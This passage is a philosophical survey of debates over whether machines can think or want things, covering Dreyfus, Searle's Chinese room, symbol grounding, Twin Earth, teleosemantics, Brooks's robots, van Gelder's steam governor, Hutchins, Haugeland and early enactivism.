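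Dreyfus added an account of bodily skill in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. A blind man using his cane attends to what it touches and is unaware of the changing pressure in his palm. Someone scratching her back doesn't just extend the movement she uses to scratch her ear, although the two places may be close together. A programmer has to calculate a path for a mechanical arm, but a person whose waving hand happens to touch something she needs can simply do the same again. Dreyfus supposed that people build up skills in this way. An observer can describe the finished skill with rules, but those rules need not play a part in producing it. The skill also carries over from one organ to another, so a person can recognize a rough surface with her hand, foot or even gaze.

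He concluded that whether artificial intelligence is possible depends on whether an artificial embodied agent is possible. He saw no reason in principle why someone couldn't build one from components sufficiently like ours, but he doubted that anyone could do it with a digital computer.

Several of Dreyfus's forecasts about digital computers have failed. When he wrote in 1965, no program could play even amateur chess, and he expected there would always be games that people could win and machines could not, though he allowed that in chess the obstacle was only practical. A program called Mac Hack beat him at chess in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Dreyfus also made a table of intelligent activities and the kind of program suited to each. He entered "None" for translating natural languages and for recognizing varied or distorted patterns, but digital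 computers now do both. These developments support the objection that the AI researcher Seymour Papert made in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), that being unable to imagine how a machine could carry out some algorithm is no reason to think that no algorithm will work.

The two failures differ, though. Deep Blue won by searching through a huge number of positions and scoring them, which is roughly the method that Dreyfus thought would soon reach its limit. Translation improved when researchers stopped writing the rules by hand. An essay by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrasts a school of AI that relied on logic and problem solving with one that relied on statistics and learning. Alberts (2020) recounts in *Not cheating on the Turing Test* that hand-written rules gave poor results on tasks that people find simple, and that researchers increasingly turned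 to statistical methods from the 1990s. The success of learned translation therefore supports Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules, but it refutes his claim that no program for a digital computer could do the task.

Dreyfus's claim about needs does not depend on any forecast. Facts are relevant only in relation to somebody's purposes. The office agent may work out that staff holidays affect the water order and that the colour of the delivery van does not, but the purpose belongs to the office, whose staff need the water. He offered this as an argument about what machines could do, and that argument has failed, because systems evidently can learn what is relevant to human purposes without having needs of their own. It is a better argument about desire. If nothing is relevant to any need of the agent's own, perhaps the agent doesn't want anything. But that conclusion also depends on the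 premise that wanting requires needs, which Dreyfus illustrated but did not prove.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's objection would apply even to a program that could do everything a person can. His immediate target was the work of Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. Told that a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which shapes to hand out in response to which other shapes, and he becomes so good at following them that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. One can set out the argument as follows:

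1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, then anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program in the room.
3. Searle does not understand Chinese.
4. So running that program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
5. Nothing in steps 1 to 3 depends on the details of the program.
6. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding or for any other intentional state.

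Searle also held that certain brain processes are enough for intentional states. He inferred that a brain does not produce such states just by running a program, and that a machine could produce them only if its causal powers were equal to the brain's. He meant only the power to produce intentional states, and did not insist on neurons. He left open whether Martians made of different materials might have that power. Asked whether a machine could think, he answered "obviously, yes", because human beings are such machines.

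According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the argument aims to refute functionalism in general and counts especially against the computational theory of mind, which treats minds as information-processing systems. But a functionalist like Lewis could accept step 6 and remain a functionalist, because his definition of Ava's desire mentions light from a bottle, a hand and a mouthful of water, none of which is part of a program.

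Defenders of the computational theory mostly attacked step 1. According to the Systems Reply, Searle in the room is like one component of a computer, and understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand nothing. He also thought the reply would attribute understanding to too many things, since his stomach processes information under some description and nobody supposes that it understands anything.

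The first answer is weaker than it looks. After the man memorizes the rules, his head contains two sets of states. In Searle's example, he answers questions about the hamburger correctly in Chinese, but when asked in English he says he has no idea what the Chinese story is about. The states behind his Chinese answers have almost no connection with his English beliefs, his plans or his speech in English. Functionalists define states by their connections, so they would expect him to deny knowing Chinese whether or not something in him understood it, and his denial cannot settle the matter. Searle replied that the two sets aren't even remotely alike, because one includes the knowledge that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the other includes only the knowledge that one squiggle follows another. He objected that anyone who concludes from the good answers that the second set must understand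 is assuming that the Turing test is adequate. That seems fair, and the defender still has to explain what could make the Chinese symbols refer to hamburgers.

The Robot Reply proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, and letting the program control how the robot moves about, hammers nails, eats and drinks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of reference, on which a word refers to a thing because of causal links between them. The reply anticipates embodied theories because it proposes to supply what the computer lacks through perceiving and acting instead of through a better program.

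Searle first pointed out that accepting the robot reply means giving up the view he was attacking, that manipulating symbols is enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from its camera, and some of those he hands out drive its motors, but he doesn't know this. He has more symbols to manipulate but understands no more than before. In his view the robot has no intentional states and moves as it does because of its wiring and its program. He agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person we would credit it with a mind, but only until we discovered that a man inside was following rules for meaningless symbols.

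Searle again judges the whole system by what the man knows. But Ava sees the bottle without any single neuron in her visual system knowing that the light comes from it. Likewise, if a causal link to hamburgers gives a symbol its meaning, it can do so without the man knowing about the link. Searle has not shown that such links are insufficient for meaning, although he is right that adding a camera does not obviously supply them.

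Like Searle, many embodied theorists would consider a program in a metal body inadequate, but they disagree with him about the body's role. Searle held that brain processes are sufficient for intentional states, so the rest of Ava's body could at most cause her desire for a drink. On the strong embodied view, the rest of her body may be part of the desire.

### Dictionaries and pure thinkers

The psychologist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's objection into a research problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asks how the meanings of symbols could be intrinsic to a system that manipulates them only by their arbitrary shapes, rather than depend on the meanings in our heads. He compares the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. A learner who looks up a word finds only more Chinese words, and looking those up leads only to more words. A code-breaker might manage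 it by drawing on a language she already knows, but a system that has to learn Chinese as its first language has no other language to draw on.

Harnad proposed to ground some words directly. A network learns to recognize the visual features that distinguish horses from other things, and the name "horse" attaches to whatever has those features. Another network does the same for stripes. Once those names are grounded, the system can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" without having met a zebra. In Harnad's hybrid model, an interpreter can no longer assign any meaning they like to the system's symbols. The model also answers Searle better than the Robot Reply did, because turning light into an image is not symbol manipulation, so a man with a rule book could not do all of the system's work.

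Harnad's proposal grounds meaning in the senses. David Chalmers argued in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023) that thought as such does not need them. He asks us to imagine a pure thinker, a being that has never had any senses but could still do arithmetic, reason logically, and think about itself and its own thoughts. If such a being is possible, the lack of senses does not by itself show that a language model cannot think. The argument seems good for this limited conclusion, although it won't persuade someone who finds the pure thinker inconceivable. It also does not explain how a thinker without senses could think about the bottle in Ava's fridge, and Harnad's dictionary problem concerns thoughts of that kind.

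Language models appear to have got a long way with the dictionary alone. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, published in December of that year, argue that the models circumvent the problem without solving it. The authors compare two routes from a person's question to a set of propositions about the world. On the human route, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, she types a prompt, the model produces an output, and she interprets that. For a question h, let P_human(h) be the propositions that a suitably idealized person could draw from the texts and P_AI(h) those that the user reads off the output. The model's answer is sound if

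P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, if it contains nothing that the first route would not support. An answer that adds soil to light and carbon dioxide, when the texts do not support soil, is a hallucination on this definition.

Soundness is a matter of reliability. The argument about grounding rests on another arrow in Floridi and colleagues' diagram, which represents experience and runs from people straight to the world. The language model's route lacks this arrow. They distinguish three ways in which people ground words: by perceiving and handling things, through reliable causal channels that carry information from the world, and by taking part in practices of giving and asking for reasons. They argue that the models have none of these and instead exploit patterns in texts by people who had already grounded the words. A user then supplies the meaning again when reading the output.

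The diagram records this conclusion but cannot establish it, because the authors chose which arrows to draw and assigned the interpretation of the output to the user. The paper's treatment of cameras and robots is its weakest part. It says that a robot lacks "experiential access" to things because it processes only digital representations of sensor data. But Ava's eyes also turn light into signals, which her brain processes. If the difference is that Ava has conscious experience, the argument depends on a theory of consciousness rather than on grounding. The argument is stronger for a model trained only on text. Most people know Paris only from what others have told them, and the paper counts this as grounded because reliable testimony and membership of a community of knowers connect those people to the city. A defender of language models could answer that the training texts are testimony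 too. But people who hear about Paris have grounded many other words for themselves, and a text-only model has not. Harnad and Chalmers disagree about whether it needs to.

### Roles that reach outside the head

Functionalists had their own reason to look beyond the program. In 1975 Putnam, one of the main founders of functionalism, described a planet called Twin Earth. It is exactly like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain a liquid with a different, long chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviated to XYZ, instead of H2O. The liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water". Suppose that Ava has a double there, identical to her if we set aside the water in her body. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, both women come home hot and say, "I want some water." Ava's word refers to H2O, while her double's refers to XYZ. Putnam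 concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

Putnam's second example doesn't depend on chemistry. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. Tyler Burge soon argued that what a speaker means also depends on the conventions of their community.

Putnam's point was about the meanings of words, but philosophers quickly applied it to thoughts. Ava's desire is for water and her double's is for XYZ, so the two desires differ in content. If functional roles end at the skin, the two desires have the same role, so functional role does not determine content. A functionalist could reply that the desires share a "narrow" content that does not depend on the women's surroundings. Gilbert Harman's bolder answer was that functional roles had always extended into the world outside the body.

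Harman described a device with three possible inputs, A, B and C. Input A leads to output X, C leads to output Y, and B has no effect. This description is complete, but nobody could tell from it that the device is an air conditioner controlled by a thermostat. Similarly, someone who knew everything about the inside of a car, but not that cars carry people along roads, would not understand what the brake pedal does. Harman thought the same was true of psychology, and that an animal has thoughts about food only if perceiving food can lead it, under certain conditions, to eat the food. Such a role, which includes things outside the animal, is a wide role. Ava and her double differ in their wide roles, because one perceives and drinks H2O and the other XYZ.

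Wide roles make Block's problem of inputs and outputs easier, since "perceives water" and "gets water" apply to a snake as well as to Ava. One objection is that only what happens inside Ava can move her legs, so the chemistry of the liquid in the bottle cannot help to explain why she walks to the fridge. Harman replied with an example in which Charles pushes Bob out of a boat and Bob drowns. Bob would have drowned whoever had pushed him, but a coroner would still want to know that it was Charles. This reply works better for explaining how Ava came to get a drink of water, which no one can do without mentioning water, than for explaining how her legs move, where her surroundings add little.

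It is harder to say which surroundings count. Harman held that we understand a brain kept alive in a vat by thinking of it as part of a person in a normal environment, much as an engineer testing a radio on a bench thinks of the broadcasts it is meant to receive. A theory then has to explain why the person's environment counts rather than the vat. Error raises a similar difficulty. If Ava mistakes white vinegar for water, vinegar has caused the state in her that water usually causes. If a state were about whatever causes it, hers would be about water-or-vinegar, and she would not have made a mistake. To say what a state is supposed to respond to, a theory needs some notion of what the state is for.

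### Content from selection and learning

Ruth Millikan, in 1984, and Fred Dretske, later that decade, based that notion on history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood, and a diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function. In teleosemantics, the view that a state's content comes from its function, a false belief is like the diseased heart because it fails to do what states of its kind are there to do.

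Dretske drew many of his examples from learning. A jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, vomits, and avoids monarchs from then on. A perceptual state that had only accompanied the sight of a monarch now controls what the bird does, because of what that state indicated. According to Dretske, the state has acquired the function of indicating monarchs. When the bird later refuses a harmless butterfly with the same markings, it misrepresents the butterfly as a monarch.

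Functions are not always so easy to identify. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's field. In the northern hemisphere this sends them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. They have made an error if the magnets' function is to indicate water without oxygen, but not if it is only to indicate the direction of the local field. Natural selection favoured the magnets for doing both. Millikan looks at the mechanism that uses the signal, in this case the one that makes the bacterium swim, and asks what had to be true for it to succeed in the past. The swimming helped only when it led to water without oxygen, so she concludes that the signal represents water without oxygen. This seems the more principled way to choose, although it can mean that a simple creature's states represent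 features it cannot detect.

On these theories, Ava's thirst has the content it does because a similar state led her ancestors to water and so helped them survive. Nobody evolved to repay loans, so the content of her intention to repay the fifty pounds has to come mainly from what she has learned, including from the many times other people have used words such as "owe" with her.

In a 1987 paper, Davidson had already described a case that challenges any such theory. He imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing beside it. The lightning destroys his body, and by coincidence the tree's molecules rearrange into an exact replica of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and continues writing an article. Davidson thought that Swampman doesn't recognize the friends, since it has never met them, that it means nothing by the word "house", since it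 never learned the word from houses, and that it has no thoughts at all.

Teleosemantics implies the same conclusion for a different reason, which is that no part of Swampman has been through selection or learning, so no part of it has a function. Many philosophers find this conclusion incredible. A swamp copy of Ava would go to the fridge when her mouth was dry and be satisfied when she had drunk, so she fits Lewis's definition of wanting a drink as well as Ava does. Millikan accepts the consequence. She offers a theory of what beliefs are in the actual world, as a chemist offers a theory of what water is, and she denies that intuitions about freak coincidences count against it. Her defence is consistent, but it is hard to accept for anyone attracted to functionalism, since it implies that two beings could be alike in every present cause and effect and only one of them would believe anything.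 On Dretske's account, the copy might at least come to have beliefs as she began to learn from what happened to her.

The debt is different, because the swamp copy never borrowed anything. She would hand over fifty pounds on Friday and say she was repaying a loan, but even a philosopher who grants her a full set of thoughts has to say that she owes nothing and is mistaken about her past. So on any theory a debt depends on history, though philosophers can dispute whether her wanting a drink does.

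Harman, Millikan and Dretske all accepted that a system's inner organization does not settle what its states are about, but none of them held that the system must be alive or have a body like ours. The office agent is causally connected with bottled water through stock counts, orders and deliveries, so its states can have wide roles. Selection requires only that things of some kind get copied or kept because of their effects, and manufacturers copy tin-openers for that reason. Machines may also have learning histories, and philosophers have since asked whether the training of a language model is one. If it is, or if a wide role is enough, the agent's record of invoice 41 can be about a real invoice and a real supplier even though the office system has no living body.

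## Bodies and surroundings in cognition, 1986 to 2000

By the mid-1990s many functionalists accepted that the outside world helps determine what a belief is about, but most still explained thinking as computation that the brain performs on inner representations. From 1986, people who studied robots, steam engines, ships' crews and everyday metaphors challenged that explanation. Their work is often grouped together as "embodied cognition", although they made different claims.

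In his 2011 book *Embodied Cognition*, Lawrence Shapiro distinguished three claims. Conceptualization is the claim that a creature's body shapes and limits the concepts it can have. Replacement is the claim that continual interaction with the surroundings accounts for what cognitive scientists had attributed to computation over representations. Constitution is the claim that the body, or even the world, is part of the mind.

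### Robots in layers

Dreyfus had argued that skilled action does not depend on following rules, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, came to a similar view by building machines. Designers of mobile robots usually divided the work into stages. One program turned sensor readings into a model of the surroundings, a second used the model to plan a route, and a third drove the motors. The robot could do nothing until every stage worked.

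Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the work of controlling a robot by behaviour, into eight levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it wanders about, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. Level 3 adds map building and route planning, and level 7 adds reasoning about how objects behave. Brooks built a complete control system for level 0, tested it thoroughly, and then added the next layer without altering the first.

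Each layer consists of small modules that send one another messages along "wires". They have no shared memory and no central controller. These are the main modules of level 0:

- Sonar turns the readings of twelve distance sensors into a rough map of the obstacles around the robot.
- Feelforce treats each obstacle as if it pushed the robot away, more strongly the nearer it is, and adds up the pushes.
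- Runaway sends a command to turn and move off whenever the total push is large enough.
- Collide halts the robot if something is dead ahead.

In level 1, a module called Wander picks a new direction about every ten seconds. Another, called Avoid, combines this direction with the total push from level 0 to produce a heading that is roughly right but misses the obstacles. Avoid's command then suppresses Runaway's, replacing it at the motor module for a fixed time. Level 0 keeps running as before, and if Avoid sends nothing, Runaway's commands get through again. Level 2 intervenes in level 1 in the same way, by looking for a corridor of free space and sending Avoid a heading that replaces Wander's random one. The robot then moves towards the corridor while Avoid still steers it around anything in its path.

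The robot spent a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room. With only level 0 running, it found an empty space and stayed there until somebody approached, and two people could herd it through a doorway. It hit nothing, although Brooks admits that the people were careful to move slowly. With level 2 running, it detoured around people who walked in front of it and still reached its destination.

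Someone watching might say that the robot wanted to reach the far end of the room and saw that a person was in the way. Brooks warned that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment, and that the observer may be ascribing the complexity to the creature. He drew a stronger conclusion in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*. Jordanous (2020), in a retrospective with the same title, describes how Brooks wanted to replace robots' explicit representations with layers of reactive behaviour. He advised using the world as its own model. A robot that can look again doesn't need a stored description that will soon be out of date. He allowed that some might call the numbers passing between modules implicit representations, but he thought they differed too much from the symbols of traditional AI to deserve the name.

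The 1986 robot does not support so strong a conclusion. At the time, Brooks still considered map making crucial, and level 0 begins by making a map of sorts. In level 2, one module stores the direction and distance of the goal, while another adds up how far the robot has travelled. The robot stops when the total is close enough to the target. If the wheels slip, the total is wrong and the robot stops in the wrong place. It seems reasonable to call these stored values representations, since they stand in for a place the robot is not continuously checking and they can be wrong. The robot does show that a machine can move sensibly round a cluttered room without one central description on which all its behaviour depends.

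The method was harder to extend to more complex tasks. Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, collected drink cans, but there is no record of it completing the whole task without a fault. Engineers who tried the design found that they could not develop the layers independently, because the upper layers interfere with the inner workings of the lower ones. Maja Matarić's robot Toto, also from MIT, built a map of landmarks within a layered system and used it to find its way, so a layered system can evidently use representations. Brooks had also expected language and reasoning to be fairly simple once a creature could move about and react, but language models have since acquired a command of language without moving about.

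### The steam governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested that the governor James Watt used on his steam engines in the eighteenth century was a better model of the mind than the computer. Two arms with heavy balls at their ends hang from a vertical spindle, which the engine turns. When the spindle speeds up, the balls rise and the throttle valve closes, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down (Leine 2004, *The Watt Governor*). If the engine runs too slowly, the arms sink and the valve opens.

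Van Gelder compared this with how a computer might do the job. A program would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. Watt's governor goes through no such steps. The angle of its arms changes according to this equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, and n is the gear ratio, so the spindle turns at nω. The length of the arms is l, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r is a friction constant. On the right, the first term describes how spinning throws the arms outwards, the second how gravity pulls them down, and the third how friction slows their movement.

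At a steady angle the arms are neither moving nor accelerating, so both derivatives are zero. Unless the arms hang straight down, the equation then reduces to

cos θ = g / (l(nω)²).

Suppose the arms are 0.4 metres long and the spindle turns at 7 radians per second, or about 67 turns a minute. With g at 9.8 metres per second squared, cos θ = 9.8 / (0.4 × 49) = 0.5, so the arms settle at 60 degrees. At 8 radians per second they would settle at about 67.5 degrees, and the valve would let less steam through.

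In practice the engine's speed keeps changing while the arms settle, because the speed affects the arms' angle at every moment and the angle affects the speed through the valve. Van Gelder thought that minds and their surroundings influence each other in the same continuous way, and that differential equations describe this better than programs do. The machine table for the Coke machine gives the order of its states but not how long each lasts. But timing is crucial to the governor, because if the valve responds too slowly, the engine's speed swings up and down instead of settling.

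One of his psychological examples was a model of decision making that Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. Suppose Ava is on the sofa, deciding whether to get up for a drink of water. On a computational account, she lists her options, estimates the likelihood and value of each outcome, and picks the best option. In Busemeyer and Townsend's model, the strength of her preference for each option rises and falls as her attention moves between the cold water and the effort of standing up, and she acts when one preference passes a threshold. The model therefore predicts how long she takes to decide as well as what she chooses.

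This was an alternative to computation, but not to functionalism. The governor's equation describes how the angle responds to speed, gravity and friction, and has no term for the material the governor is made of. A chip-controlled electric motor could follow the same equation closely enough to keep an engine steady. A functionalist can accept van Gelder's picture by defining roles by the speed of events as well as their order.

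If replacement holds for all cognition, a robot needs the right continuous interaction with its surroundings, and a better inner model won't make up for the lack of it. The office agent would then be a poor candidate for a mind, since it takes in text, works on it and produces more text, in a sequence much like that of van Gelder's imaginary computerized governor.

### Whether the arm angle represents speed

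Van Gelder denied that the governor contains representations. He agreed that the angle of the arms is correlated with the speed of the engine, but many things are correlated without one representing the other. The correlation is also imperfect, because the arms take time to respond when the speed changes. In the example above, the arms would hang straight down at any speed below about 47 turns a minute. He also thought that once we have the equations, calling the angle a representation adds nothing to the explanation.

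William Bechtel gave the main reply in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998). He pointed out that one function of a representation is to stand in for something outside the system. The valve has to open and close according to the engine's speed, but the arms move it, so their angle stands in for the speed. The angle can also misrepresent the speed. If a rusty hinge holds the arms at 60 degrees while the engine races, the valve stays where it should be for a lower speed. Millikan and Dretske could also say that the angle represents the speed, since Watt linked the arms to the valve so that their angle would control it according to speed.

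Bechtel seems to be right about the governor, because we cannot explain why the linkage is there without mentioning that the angle of the arms varies with the speed of the engine. But this is a very undemanding sort of representation. The arms cannot stand in for the speed of an engine somewhere else, or for tomorrow's speed. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that some problems are "representation-hungry", because they involve things that are absent or merely possible, or things that share no physical feature the senses could detect. Ava's intention to repay fifty pounds is such a case, because it concerns next Friday and a debt she cannot see or touch. Even if she can steer round a chair without an inner model of it, she can hardly plan to repay a loan without something inside her, or in her notes, that stands in for the loan.

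Representations do not require a digital computer either. Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, agrees with van Gelder that the brain is more like a governor than a Turing machine, but argues that it still represents things. On his view, parts of the world are represented by attractors, which are patterns of activity into which a changing system tends to fall. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, objects that embodied theorists have relied too much on intuitions about very simple systems such as the governor. He recommends as a model the MONIAC, a hydraulic computer in which moving water represented the flow of money through an economy. It worked as continuously as Watt's governor, but economists used it to compute. Even in Busemeyer and Townsend's model, some quantities represent possible gains and losses. Van Gelder's examples therefore count against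 digital symbols more than against representation as such.

### Up, down and more

Shapiro's conceptualization claim comes mainly from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who wrote *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) and *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999). They claimed that people understand abstract matters by drawing on bodily experience. For example, a child who watches someone fill a glass sees the water level rise. After many such experiences, the child associates "more" with "up", even for things that have no height. People say that prices rise, and that Ava's bank balance will go down when she repays her colleague. Lakoff and Johnson held that people also think about amounts in this way.

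They asked what "up" could mean to a spherical being that lived outside any gravitational field and knew of nothing else. It would have no head or feet, and nothing around it would fall. If people's concept of quantity is partly built from their concept of height, the sphere's concept of quantity must differ from theirs.

However, the sphere could presumably still count, and it might agree with Ava about which of two debts is larger. It would then be odd to deny that it has the concept of "more". Perhaps it only lacks one way of picturing quantity. Metaphors in ordinary speech cannot settle this, because people may keep using a phrase long after they have stopped thinking of its bodily origin. Psychologists later ran experiments to test whether understanding such words still involves bodily systems.

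Conceptualization implies that a robot whose body differs from ours would have different concepts, which matters on the content reading of the question. A robot that stands upright, pours water and sometimes falls over could learn about height in much the way a child does, even if its body is plastic. A machine with no body could at best learn about height from what people have written.

### Finding a ship's position

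The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins was more interested in people's surroundings than in their bodies. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he described the work of the navigation team on a US Navy helicopter carrier he called the *Palau*. Near land, the team worked out the ship's position every few minutes from bearings on landmarks. If a lighthouse lies due east of the ship and a tower lies due north, the ship must be where a line running west from the lighthouse crosses a line running south from the tower. A bearing on a third landmark provides a check.

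No single member of the team did all of this.

| Crew member | Information held | Information passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing taker, one on each side of the ship | What the landmark looks like and its direction through a sight | A number of degrees, by telephone |
| Recorder | The time, the chosen landmarks and the reported numbers | The signal to take bearings, and a written log |
| Plotter | The chart and the three bearings | The ship's position, its expected position at the next fix, and the next landmarks to use |

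A bearing taker can do his job without knowing where the ship is, and the plotter doesn't need to look at the lighthouse. The plotter relies on the work of surveyors who measured the coast long before, which is recorded in the chart. The chart's makers drew it so that a fixed compass direction appears as a straight line, which lets the plotter find the position with a pencil and a protractor instead of trigonometry.

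Procedures also simplify the work. If a ship moves 1,500 yards between two positions recorded three minutes apart, the navigator can drop the last two zeros to get its speed, 15 knots (nautical miles per hour). This works because a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, but the navigator doesn't need to think about either fact.

Hutchins was on board when the gyrocompass failed, and the crew had to calculate each true bearing by adding several corrections. At first they divided the sums between them haphazardly. After a few dozen bearings they settled into an efficient division of labour that none of them had planned.

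He concluded that a team and its instruments can have cognitive abilities that no member has. Unlike Brooks and van Gelder, he kept the concepts of representation and computation, but he located much of both outside the head, in spoken numbers, log entries and pencil lines. His view of Searle's Chinese room was therefore close to the Systems Reply.

The study is good evidence that cognition is embedded, since the plotter could not have done the job without the chart. It is weaker evidence that the chart is part of anybody's mind, because a tool can be indispensable without being part of its user. The study also does not show that the crew as a whole *believes* that the ship is in a certain place, since the plotter's belief may be enough to explain what the crew does next.

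The office agent is embedded much as the plotter is. People designed the stock database, numbered the invoices and wrote the bank's software, and their work reduces paying a supplier to a few simple steps. A theorist of embedded cognition has no reason to count this against the agent, since people depend on such arrangements too.

### Haugeland on interfaces

The American philosopher John Haugeland went further in his mid-1990s essay "Mind Embodied and Embedded". He began by asking when something counts as a separate component of a system. A component is relatively self-contained and meets other components at an interface, where the interactions are well defined, reliable and fairly simple. The amplifier and loudspeaker of a stereo system are components, because only a signal along a wire passes between them and the owner can replace either one. A lump sawn out of the amplifier at random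 is not a component, because it has too many connections to the rest of the amplifier.

His argument about the mind then runs roughly as follows:

1. The mind is a separate component only if it meets the body, and the body meets the world, at fairly simple and well-defined interfaces.
2. In skilled perception and action there are no such interfaces.
3. So the mind is not a component that we can separate from the body and the world.

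In support of the second step, he considered typing the letter A. The nerve signals that bring a finger down on the right key depend on the length of that finger, the condition of the muscles and the position of the hand at that moment, so the same signals would probably make someone else's finger miss the key. The nerves therefore carry no instruction to type A that any body could follow. He made a similar point about the world with a drive to San Jose. He could get there by picking the right road and staying on it, so much of his ability to find the city lay in the road.

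The second step may well be true of typing and other bodily skills, but it does not hold for every robot. Most of the processing for Brooks's 1986 machine took place on a computer elsewhere in the building, which exchanged commands and sensor readings with the robot over a radio link of 12 kilobits per second. Error correction cut the effective rate by more than half. The robot's control system was therefore connected to its body through a narrow, well-defined interface, much like the wire between an amplifier and a loudspeaker. Haugeland could plausibly reply that a robot would need a far richer connection to move as deftly as a person. But Ava's intention to repay her colleague doesn't seem to depend on deftness. She can carry it out by handing over banknotes, tapping a phone or asking her sister to pay.

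The first step is also open to doubt. Even when two things interact too closely to have a simple interface, we may still be able to say which of them has the beliefs. Haugeland's argument shows at most that we cannot explain a skill by studying the brain alone, which is not enough to establish that the body and surroundings are part of the mind.

If constitution is true, a robot's mind consists of its program, its body and perhaps parts of the room. Copying the program into a different body would therefore not copy the whole mind. Shapiro thought this need not conflict with mainstream cognitive science, since a computational process could run partly outside the brain. A functionalist can likewise agree that a person's arm is part of a skill, and add that a metal arm would do as well if it played the same role.

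None of these arguments requires the body to be alive. Van Gelder's model for replacement was an iron governor, and Brooks worked with a wheeled machine. The creature in Lakoff and Johnson's example must be able to tell up from down and watch a glass fill, but it need not digest food or grow. Haugeland's test concerns how closely things interact, and he applied it to roads as well as arms. Brooks did say in 1986 that he wanted to build "artificial beings" that could survive for months without human help, and he called such robots self-sustaining. A robot might manage this by finding a socket before its battery ran down and avoiding stairs. It would not have to make or replace its own parts, as Ava's body does using what she eats and drinks.

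## Enactivism and the living organism, 1991 to 2010

If a robot fails to find a socket before its battery runs down, it still exists, and somebody can plug it in a week later and start the same robot up again. An animal that fails to find food dies. Enactivists think this difference explains why an animal can want something and a robot, so far, cannot. They took the idea from a theory of what makes a thing alive, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s.

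### From self-production to mind

Maturana and Varela's name for the organization of a living thing was "autopoiesis", meaning self-production. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, give the definition that Varela used in the 1990s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and these components

- continuously regenerate the network that produces them, and
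- make the system a distinct unit in the space where they exist.

The standard example is a single living cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell build the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars, but people have to build and repair the factory.

Immanuel Kant had described organisms in similar terms in 1790. A tree grows leaves, and the leaves feed the tree, so the tree is both cause and effect of itself. The parts of a watch also exist for the sake of one another, but they do not make one another. Kant inferred that an organism's purposes are its own, whereas a watch has a purpose only because people want to tell the time.

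Biologists still dispute whether a multicellular animal is itself autopoietic or only consists of cells that are. Varela also disliked that other writers had begun applying the word to social institutions. In the late 1970s he therefore introduced a broader notion, autonomy, for any set of processes that depend on one another for their existence and together form a recognizable unit. He counted the nervous and immune systems as autonomous.

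Enactivism got its name from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which Varela wrote with the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. They argued that what an animal perceives depends partly on its own body and activity, so perception is not simply the recovery of features from a ready-made world. For example, most people have three types of colour-sensitive cell in the eye and pigeons have more, so the two species sort light differently, and it makes little sense to ask which sees the true colours. The book drew on Buddhist psychology and on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, but contained little of Varela's biology. It even praised Brooks's layered robots as a fully enactive approach to AI. Froese and Ziemke think few enactivists would now agree, because those robots do not produce themselves.

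Thompson brought the biology back after Varela's death in 2001. Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, a talk in Varela's memory, connected autopoiesis with purpose and with the experience of having a body, and Thompson (2007), in *Mind in life*, developed the connection at book length. The argument, in the version that Froese and Ziemke adapted from Thompson, has five steps:

1. Living things produce themselves and regulate their own condition.
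2. Anything that produces itself has an identity of its own, which nobody else gave it.
3. A thing with such an identity also has a world, meaning surroundings in which some things matter to it.
4. To have both is to engage in sense-making, that is, to treat things as good or bad for one's own continuation.
5. Sense-making is cognition.

Sugar illustrates the third step. A sugar molecule has the same structure whether or not anything eats it, but it is food only for a creature whose metabolism can use it. Few people would dispute that, but it is controversial to claim that the sugar therefore matters *to* the creature, in a way that sugar dissolving in a test tube does not matter to the test tube.

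### Precariousness and concern

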